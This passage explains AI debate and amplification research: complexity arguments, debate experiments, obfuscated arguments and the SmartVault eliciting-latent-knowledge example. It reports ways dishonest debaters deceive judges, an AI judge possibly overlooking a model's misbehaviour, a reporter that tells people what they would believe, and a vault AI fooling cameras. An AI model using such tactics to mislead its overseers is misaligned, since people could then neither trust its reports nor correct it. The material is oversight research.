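2. If Alice makes one statement, x, the answer is yes when some x gives H(q, x) = 1. This covers NP. For a sudoku, x would be the completed grid.
3. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Logicians write this as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) and call the class of such problems Σ₂P.
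4. Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula. With n statements, the class is ΣₙP.
5. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

The last step relies on a standard theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula. The idea behind the theorem also works as a debate. A computer with limited memory may run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for the judge to follow. Alice must state what the memory holds at the end of the run and what it held halfway through. If her final state is wrong, her account of at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

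Two simple formulas, each with two true-or-false variables, x and y, illustrate what the judge does and doesn't check. The first claim is that some x makes "(x or y) and (x or not y)" true for every y. The second is that some x differs from every y. Alice defends each claim by choosing x, and Bob attacks it by choosing y.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | (x or y) and (x or not y) | x differs from y |
|---|---|---|---|
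| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

For the formula with "or" and "and," Alice chooses x = true. Both parts are then true whatever Bob does, so she wins, and the claim is correct. For the claim that some x differs from every y, Bob copies Alice's choice, so she loses whichever value she picks, and the claim is false. If Bob had to choose first, Alice could always win by picking the opposite value, because for every y there is some x that differs from it.

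In each debate the judge sees one value of x and one value of y, and so checks only a single row of the table. That row is good evidence about the rest of the table only if both debaters chose well. Suppose Alice claims that some x differs from every y and chooses true for x, and Bob carelessly chooses false for y. The judge sees that the two values differ and correctly follows the rules by awarding the win to Alice, but her claim is false and she won only because of Bob's mistake.

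With two variables, the judge could easily have checked all four rows. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ rows, but the judge in a debate still sees only one of them, with 300 values to plug in.

### Why the number of rounds has to grow

Counting primes shows how a debate can deal with an exponentially large collection. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Asked how many are in each half, she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the upper range again, and she claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. After one more challenge, she has to say which of 15 and 16 is prime. Neither is, so the judge only has to check that her counts add up at each step and that the number she picks isn't prime.

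Counting the primes below a 300-digit number works the same way and takes about 1,000 challenges, each halving the disputed range. With a fixed limit of ten challenges, the debaters would still disagree about roughly 10²⁹⁷ numbers. Splitting the range into a thousand parts at each challenge would still leave about 10²⁷⁰. Any fixed number of rounds is too few once the question is long enough, which is why complexity theorists expect the classes ΣₙP to fall short of PSPACE however large n is. A limit that grows with the number of digits avoids this problem.

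The argument shows that supervision need not limit what a model can learn to answer, but not that anyone can build the debaters. To defend an honest count, Alice has to know the number of primes in every range that Bob might challenge. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps for a 300-digit number, which no computer could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed this requirement with a protocol that lets an honest debater with limited computing power win.

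Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and pointed out several gaps in it. Real judges make mistakes. The halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance, such as a weather forecast. A dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that each hour of weather looked plausible but the week as a whole was extremely unlikely, leaving Bob no single false step to point to. He could show a different, equally plausible week, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast.

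Games such as Go fit the argument best because they already have two sides with opposed interests. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that any two-player zero-sum game can be seen as a debate about who wins it, but few real problems take this form. For other problems, people have to hope that a judge's sense of a good argument can do what the score does in Go.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

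Language models were too weak in 2018 to argue in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize a digit from a few nonblank pixels chosen at random. The two debaters saw the whole image, and one always argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing nonblank pixels, which they could not falsify, until the judge had seen four or six.

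In one game the image showed a 5 and the liar argued for a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater then revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes are blank, and the judge correctly chose 5.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two ways. In the stricter version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. In the looser version, the judge could pick any of the ten digits, and every wrong pick counted as a win for the liar. The table shows how often the correct answer won, averaged over games in which the honest debater moved first and games in which the liar did.

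| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The strict version wasn't easy for the honest debater, because the experiment tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Commitment still made a large difference, since a committed liar has to convince the judge of one particular lie, while a liar who can change the answer needs only to confuse the judge. With four pixels, an honest debater who moved first won 83.8% of the time against a committed liar but only 51.0% against an uncommitted one, hardly better than with random pixels.

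The lies that succeeded mostly involved 8 and 9. For example, the judge was easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rule against revealing blank pixels. The quickest way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest debater could not do that. An honest debater can therefore lose because the rules exclude the most useful evidence.

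The debaters were untrained and chose their pixels with a search that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge to evaluate them. The results therefore describe nearly the best possible play against a fixed judge and do not show whether a model would learn to play that way. Random pixels are also a weak baseline for debate. A single honest helper who chose all six pixels would presumably have done better than debate, but Irving and colleagues did not test one.

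### Cats, dogs and human judges

The researchers also played a version with people in all three roles. Two players saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and a judge who couldn't see it had to decide which it was. The players could say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles to show the judge where things were. Each could also reveal one pixel of the photo.

The option to reveal one pixel gives evidence about pixels that stay hidden. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so his silence suggests that she is right. In a typical game, the image shows a cat, and Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit, until they disagree about a pixel that Alice can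 reveal.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to someone who knew how to play, and the honest player usually won. They usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance, because making up a detailed and consistent picture takes time. This was reasonable for human players, but an AI liar might not need the extra time, and the honest player would then lose one of the advantages they had in these games. The games were informal, and Irving and colleagues gave no count of wins and losses.

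A pixel can show that a spot is dark, but not whether the spot is part of a nose or a patch of dark fur. If the players agree about the colors but disagree about what they mean, the judge has to rely on their own knowledge of cats and dogs. Many disputes are also about how to interpret agreed facts. In a debate over a new drug, for example, both sides may accept a measurement but disagree about what it implies.

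In both experiments the debaters saw the full picture and the judge did not, so showing it to the judge would have answered the question. This design, called an information gap, stands in for AI systems that think better than their judges, but seeing a source doesn't help a judge who can't follow the reasoning in it. The digit game had no human judge and no language, and the photo game had no AI. Neither involved a question on which the judge had strong opinions. Irving and colleagues listed debates about moral questions with biased judges among the experiments still to do.

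### One branch of the same tree

Amplification uses a whole tree of questions, while debate follows a single branch of it. Irving and colleagues still expected the two methods to be similarly powerful in theory, because games of polynomial length and trees of polynomial depth can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE.

Amplification and debate may differ in practice when a question has very many parts. Suppose there are a million possible vacation destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament with about 20 levels, while a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice's best strategy is to name the best. The debaters must therefore search the million destinations themselves, whereas amplification does the search through its tree of comparisons.

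The methods also differ in how mistakes are found. In amplification, a mistake goes unnoticed if asking about it takes superhuman skill. In debate, a capable opponent has a reason to look for the mistake and steer the argument toward it. But debate gives less detailed feedback. Amplification teaches the model at every step, while the verdict on a debate doesn't show which statement won or lost it. Developers could reduce these differences by training amplification's questioner to expose the answerer's mistakes, or by giving debaters human statements to learn from.

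### Does debate presuppose honest AI?

Bob doesn't need to care about the truth to expose Alice's lies, because he only needs to want to win. Critics of debate object that it assumes what it is supposed to produce, since developers would already need an AI that wants the truth to come out. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers have to structure debates so that arguments that are merely hard to refute cannot beat a debater who tells the truth and explains it well. Under such rules, even a debater with no interest in honesty would do best by being honest.

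This answers the objection well but leaves much unproven. Even if honesty is a winning strategy, it may not be the only one, and a debater might also win by defending a true answer with a bad argument that the opponent fails to expose. The judge must also want the truth, which is a fair assumption about a person. But developers may need AI judges to save time, and an AI judge might deliberately overlook bad behavior by the model it is judging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests using a model from the previous generation as the judge and testing it with planted failures. The older model must itself be trustworthy, though, and the tests work only if it can't tell planted failures from real ones.

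Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI to be as convincing as possible also sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but then the two could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. If their interests are opposed, each has a reason to expose the other. The two also have to be about equally strong, since Bob can't refute lies that are too clever for him. Using the same model for both sides helps. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to explain to the judge.

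Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues described how training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Letting the model also play against older versions of itself sometimes prevents this, but is not guaranteed to. Irving and colleagues also had no firm argument that debaters who play almost perfectly will be almost honest. They hoped such debaters would miss some arguments but not try to mislead anyone.

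Seven years later, Google DeepMind's researchers still said that a major focus of current work was the claim that lies are easier to refute than to defend. They planned to concentrate on debate more than on similar methods, partly because its theory can be studied before superhuman AI exists. Shah wrote in early 2025 that all of this theory depends on how debaters behave at equilibrium, which they reach only through training. Shah agreed that debate did not work yet, but thought the team would more likely than not get decent results with language models by the end of that year, possibly on a toy problem. Shah thought the main obstacle, and perhaps the only one, was that the models were not yet capable enough.

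## Trials with people in 2019 and 2020, and arguments too long to check

The 2018 photo game hid the picture from the judge. In OpenAI's next trials, in the second half of 2019, the judges could read the whole question but didn't know enough physics to answer it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates, in which people also took the place of the AI debaters. The team, which included Irving and Long Ouyang, reasoned that if no set of rules could get human experts to give a layperson honest answers, it would probably be hard to get honest answers from AI experts too.

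### Physics for people who know little physics

In each debate, two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. It chose such a high target because it wanted lying to be at a systematic disadvantage, which a small statistical edge for the truth would not show.

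The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. In one of them, three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second some unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. The reader has to work out what happens to the water level in each bath when the ice melts. A forum post by neorich, *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, gives the book's answer that the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third goes down. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the melted ice fills exactly that space. The spike pushes aside its own weight of water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks.

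At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates also didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team then gave up on statistical comparisons and played mostly among themselves. Whenever a dishonest player found a way to win, the team tried to work out why it worked and changed the rules. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The team published no win rates, so the trials are better evidence of how debates fail than of how often they fail.

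### Pinning down a dishonest debater

Free-form debates often failed to narrow down to one small claim that the judge could check. In a debate about icebergs, one player asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest player avoided answering by pretending not to understand the question and asking one of their own. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with. Dishonest players also won by framing the problem misleadingly and then making only true statements within that frame.

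More careful judges would not have solved this problem. Barnes explained to Filan that when two physicists each claim the other has made a mistake, a layperson listening to them can't tell which claim to pursue. The physicists can tell, so the rules need to make use of their knowledge.

Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims and at most 250 characters, then object to parts of each other's argument. Each player either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue.

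### Cross-examining a copy

Splitting an argument into short pieces made another trick easier. A dishonest player argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the bath overflows. Suppose 90 liters of the iceberg are under water at first, 80 of ice and 10 of trapped air. Once water has replaced the air, the iceberg sinks until 90 liters of ice are under water. More ice is now below the surface, but the iceberg still pushes aside 90 liters of water, so the bath does not overflow.

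If the opponent denies that the displacement increased, the dishonest player says that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the opponent instead denies that this would make the bath overflow, the dishonest player says that it meant the ice and the air. Each defense works in the round where it is used, and honest players often failed to expose the switch within 250 characters. Judges also couldn't simply punish vague language, because at that length honest players were vague too.

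The team addressed this by adding cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved immediately after every statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick whichever meaning would help it win. If it keeps giving the same answer, the opponent can attack the part of the argument that the answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

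For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It gets five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10." If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because the only prime in that range is 7. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater which meaning it was using before deciding what to attack.

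Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can prepare for every turn a debate might take. The idea of questioning a copy came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

The trials tested cross-examination only approximately, because the team could not copy its human players the way developers can copy an AI model. In one substitute, the players went back to the disputed statement and replayed the debate whenever a clarification surprised the opponent, which required some good faith. Another substitute, which the team had not yet tried when it described the rules, was to have a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer the question.

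In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. But Barnes and colleagues suspected that this version of debate has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater has to give the same answers as its own copies while keeping its opponent, which is also a copy, from predicting them.

### Further tricks and rules

The rules kept growing in 2020. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe several more tricks and the rules that answered them.

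| Trick | Rule |
|---|---|
| Make statements that are all true but together suggest something false | The opponent can make the next round about which answer the statements support |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, and look better 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, so a confident mistake costs a lot |
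| Rely on two claims that can't both be true when nobody knows which is false | The opponent can call the first claim 50% likely, and the second 0% likely if the first is true |

Under the payment rule, an honest debater who knows where a mistake is can pay several times to steer the debate toward it, then win back more than they spent. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep paying but will never reach a mistake. Like the halving argument in the 2018 proof, the rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

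### Water from two pipes

Barnes ran into an exception while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Without friction, Barnes reasoned, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued as follows:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, water has lower pressure where it flows faster.
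2. The principle applies when no energy is lost.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. According to the principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
5. Water from that pipe therefore squirts farther.

If the perpetual motion argument is right, these steps must contain a mistake. But Barnes, playing the honest debater, could not say where. A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing because it is short and simple, but the judge would then have been comparing two whole arguments, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

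By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano could easily construct an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying. They called these obfuscated arguments, meaning long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which. It matters that the dishonest debater can't tell either, because the two AI debaters would be copies of the same model, and if one could find an error, the other probably could too.

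### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument depends on 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Nobody knows which one, so the honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere and that each step has a 1% chance of being it. If the judge has time to check only one step and picks it at random, the judge will find the error 1% of the time. Checking ten steps raises the chance to 10%, and a 95% chance requires checking 95 steps.

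Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either. With 128 steps, a debater who knows where the error is can reach it in seven choices, but one who has to guess has a 1 in 128 chance of choosing the correct half every time, the same as picking one step at random.

Random checks work much better when an argument has many errors. If 30 of the 100 steps were wrong, checking five at random would reveal at least one error 84% of the time. A judge can therefore still trust a long argument after a few checks if it has so much independent support that only many errors could overturn it. This doesn't apply to arguments in which every step is essential, because a single error can overturn them.

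There is a simple recipe for hiding a single error. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement, F. They pick another statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but you can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim the same way using new statements, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, one of which is wrong. For a physics question, A would be a relevant claim that an honest debater might make. The debater repeats the procedure until they either are defending something true or have enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

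### Why judges can't just distrust long arguments

If a judge rejected every long argument that the other debater insisted contained an error, dishonest debaters would defeat true arguments by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere but that they can't find it. If the judge instead accepted every long argument in which nobody could point to an error, dishonest debaters would win with obfuscated ones. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two kinds of argument apart, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right.

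Honest arguments about the physics puzzles were also long. One already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written. On the smallest claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%). A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A judge who rejects 2% of sound claims would, on average, reject two steps of a flawless 100-step argument.

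Sometimes an honest debater can explain why an argument deserves suspicion. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which is extremely hard. Still, the honest debater can point out that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. It is therefore good evidence for the proof that nobody has found an error in it, but no evidence for the dishonest claims that nobody has found a factor.

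Barnes and Christiano knew of no such difference in the physics debates. Objecting that nobody would naturally reason as the dishonest debater did would not have helped, because honest experts often reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct, and then have to build a long argument from scratch for someone who doesn't share their experience.

### How far this limits debate and amplification

The debaters in the 2018 proof had unlimited computing power. Nobody expected that of real models, but Barnes and Christiano concluded that researchers had been too optimistic in hoping that clever models could find their way through enormous arguments without working through every step. They argued that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which resembles NP except that whoever checks the solution may make random choices. Instead of debating,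 both sides could then write out their full arguments and let an AI model trained to imitate a human checker go through every step.

This would still allow people to rely on arguments that are too long for them to read. But the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation available for training, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small. Experts can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The same may be true of AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later noted that even when a model's own computation is short, the version that humans can judge may be far too long for the model to produce.

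The problem also affects amplification, even though it has no debaters trying to win. Someone might split the question about RSA-2048 into whether it has a factor below X and whether it has one above X. If the model can't answer these questions and says no to both, the combined answer will be wrong. A reader asked about amplification under the December post and was told that one can't always distinguish such a tree of questions from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. A longer post on the subject was promised, but another reader later looked for it and couldn't find it.

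### Suggested solutions

One reader of the December post suggested that the debaters could argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. The person who replied called this the obvious next step, but doubted that an honest debater could defend the accusation. For example, a physicist may know from experience that a problem gets messy if analyzed in terms of forces but stays simple in terms of energy, yet have no proof to offer a layperson. The dishonest debater could then claim the opposite experience.

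Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's text. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported claim. According to the reply, this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down, so debate still can't get beyond MA.

Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was less worried. Shah wasn't sure the problem would arise in practice, and thought that techniques for making models robust should be able to deal with it, but also felt very confused about how this would work and wanted more research.

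There was some reason to doubt how serious the problem was. In August 2020, Barnes had invited people who were very good at deception to try to beat trained honest debaters, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, but the December post gives no win rates. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, the researchers said they had not tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy works, but had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could probably get good at making them with practice. Their case therefore rests mainly on the logic of the recipe and on the fact that the people who wrote the arguments could see no way to tell them from honest ones.

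Barnes and Christiano saw more promise in a method they called imitative generalization, which checks what models learn from data. Suppose a model learns dog breeds from photos in which every husky stands in snow. It may then fail to recognize a husky on grass. With this method, the computer searches for written instructions that let people label the photos correctly, and people judge whether the instructions are plausible. "Look for snow" fits the photos as well as a description of the dog does, but most people would find it an odd way to define a breed. People then use the best instructions to label new photos, and a model learns from those labels. For harder subjects, the instructions could be far too long for one person to read, so people would need debate or amplification to judge them. Barnes told Filan that the team had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. Other researchers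 kept working on the rules of debate, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules meant to deal with obfuscated arguments.

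## The 2021 argument that AI help extends human judgment only so far

An obfuscated argument can win a debate because neither debater can find its flaw. A year after describing this problem, Christiano asked what worries would remain if somebody solved it and every other known problem with debate and amplification. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) answered that people might still be unable to tell whether an AI system had done something disastrous, because the system could have learned facts that would take too much work to explain to them.

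### A diamond on camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The right combination of its many devices can stop even sophisticated robbers, but nobody knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

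Many of the actions will be too complicated for people to follow. If a video shows the diamond still on its pedestal, the vault may have kept the robbers out. But people would see the same video if the vault had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. Raters were similarly fooled when the robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, because a strong enough search might find a way to fool every camera. They also thought that something had already gone wrong if people needed more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

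They preferred to question the predictor. If it can predict exactly what the camera will show after the diamond is swapped out, some part of its calculations must reflect the swap. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is easy to understand, and a truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody could follow how the swap worked. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report facts like this that it uses to make its predictions but that the camera doesn't show.

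### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose developers add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They can train it on simple scenes, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and reward it for answers that people know are right. They then have to hope that its answers will be equally truthful about scenes that nobody understands.

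This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. One, the direct translator, finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it in human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people would describe the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator looks up where the diamond is and reports which description fits.

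The other, the human simulator, takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is in the room.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer people can vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
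| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A clumsy robber tapes a photo over the lens and takes it | No | No | No |
| The vault swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes | None |

Training can use only the first three scenes, and both reporters get a perfect score on them. A million more scenes like these wouldn't distinguish the two, because when people judge a scene correctly, what they believe is true. If people misjudge some scenes, the human simulator even scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. And if training does produce the human simulator, the vault will again search for whatever fools people.

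Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. They don't predict that the reporter will become a human simulator instead, but they worry that nothing in the training data rules that out.

### Assuming that debate and amplification work

One way to tell the reporters apart is to get correct answers about scenes that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined such ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a case, however unlikely, where that method would produce a bad reporter.

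The builder might ask someone to operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would score badly. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would score perfectly and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

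The builder's next idea is for AI assistants to teach people the missing physics, with debate, amplification or a similar method keeping the assistants honest. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these methods work, so that the assistants do research and honestly describe what they find, as well as their abilities and resources allow. The people who operate the vault and label the scenes then know everything the assistants can teach them.

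The breaker replies that people and their assistants might need more resources than the predictor to learn the same things. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers in whatever direction improves its predictions. Nobody has to understand these changes, but when people and their assistants learn by considering arguments, proposing hypotheses and running experiments, somebody has to understand each step. There is no obvious reason why the two ways of acquiring a given piece of knowledge should take the same resources. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a model that could also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train.

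Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor costs $100 million to train and developers can spend another $10 million on supervising it. If discovering and explaining everything it has learned would cost $1 billion, the assistants will get through only part of it, and even though they are honest, they can't report what they haven't found. A reporter that outputs what the best-taught person would believe will then match every label, but it will miss a theft that can be recognized only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

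If the predictor itself took part in the debate, it would gain nothing from knowledge that it couldn't turn into an argument the judge could check. A debater wins by convincing the judge, and "The diamond is gone, though I can't show you how I know" is no more convincing than the opposite claim. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined combining the methods the other way around, so that debaters arguing about what an AI should do could support their predictions with answers from a reporter that people already had reason to trust.

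### Looking inside the predictor

The builder could also try imitative generalization, which searches for the instructions that help people make the best predictions. This would give people the benefits of gradient descent more directly. However, the best instructions might describe the world without mentioning diamonds or robbers. People who followed them could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

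Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. If we could watch the code run, we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to everyday things we know. The comparison points to a weakness in the argument about effort, because understanding something a model has already learned may take much less work than discovering it independently. They didn't count this approach as a solution, because they couldn't yet say how people would recognize the right correspondence in whatever model they had.

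They also looked for ways to make training favor the direct translator, such as penalizing a reporter for waiting to answer. The predictor computes that a theft has happened before it computes the whole video, so the translator can answer early, while the human simulator usually has to wait to see what will be visible. But if a robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and only later decides whether to steal anything, the penalty favors the human simulator, because it can immediately predict that people will believe the diamond is safe.

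Another idea is to compare answers across scenes. If tampering is visible in only one of two nearly identical scenes, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a bad reporter would have to give consistent answers across an enormous number of possible scenes. That might take more computation than answering honestly, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspected that there would always be some way to cheat.

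None of these ideas worked in every case, but they left the three unsure whether the problem has a fundamental obstacle. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it can be solved in the worst case. The limit they described therefore applies to people who learn from debate and amplification, but may not apply to every method of supervision.

### Testing the premises

Under the argument, a method must work in the worst case. The breaker wins by describing a single possible situation in which explaining some knowledge is harder than acquiring it. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible, but acknowledge that somebody might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Debate and amplification therefore aren't guaranteed to work, but the argument doesn't establish where their limit is or whether any real system will go beyond it.

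They chose this strict standard because a method that works only while AI can't outsmart people might fail, with little warning, soon after AI becomes able to. Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, has a similar worry about training that works on easy cases. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained Sparrow on poetry, it readily wrote horrible poems about racism.

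Sparrow was much weaker than current models. Irving accepted that better models may generalize better, and mentioned recent OpenAI research in which training on good behavior improved behavior elsewhere. But he thought developers were relying too heavily on such generalization. Given evidence of this kind, the human simulator is plausible but not inevitable.

Knowledge does often seem to come without an explanation. Irving pointed out that people often guess an answer from experience and then produce a convincing justification, and that models do the same. But some knowledge is easy to check however a model found it, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The argument is therefore much weaker in mathematics than in the SmartVault, where people have no independent way to detect a good enough fake.

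The other premise is that a supervised system must need only slightly more computation than an unsupervised one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want this because otherwise developers will be tempted to skip the supervision. The premise is partly political. Irving suggested that developers could perhaps use methods that are 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause, which would be hard in an all-out race.

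With the invented figures above, ten times the resources would be just about enough. If explaining the predictor's knowledge took a thousand times the resources used to train it, no pause of that kind would help. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate the real ratio, so we know that more resources would extend the reach of oversight but not by how much.

### Problems too hard for the game, and errors that add up

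Debate and amplification also have limits unrelated to hidden knowledge. Even perfect players couldn't settle problems beyond PSPACE, or beyond NEXP if the rules allow cross-examination.

Changing the rules can move this boundary. In a note on consistency checks, Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain that a single witness can work out the most convincing reply to a judge using a polynomial amount of memory, so a careful judge can't rely on that witness for anything beyond PSPACE. Two witnesses who can't hear each other find it much harder to lie, because they have to keep their stories consistent without knowing what the other has said. Two cooperating witnesses questioned separately can establish more than two opposing debaters can.

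The predictor has already calculated whether the diamond is in the room, so the question isn't hard in this sense. Debate could settle every question in PSPACE and still give the wrong answer to this one. People might also understand all the information a model holds and still face a problem that no debate can settle.

Accumulated error can cause trouble even when every question is easy and all the helpers are honest. Suppose that in amplification each question splits into three, and that this happens at four levels. The tree then ends in 3⁴ = 81 small questions. If the model gets each of them right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 81 answers are right is

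0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

More than half of such trees will contain a wrong answer at the bottom. Someone also has to combine three answers at each of 40 points higher up. If these steps go wrong 1% of the time too, the chance of a tree with no errors is only 30%. A fifth level of splitting would produce 243 small questions, with a 9% chance of getting them all right. Not every error changes the final answer, but some questions need every part to be right.

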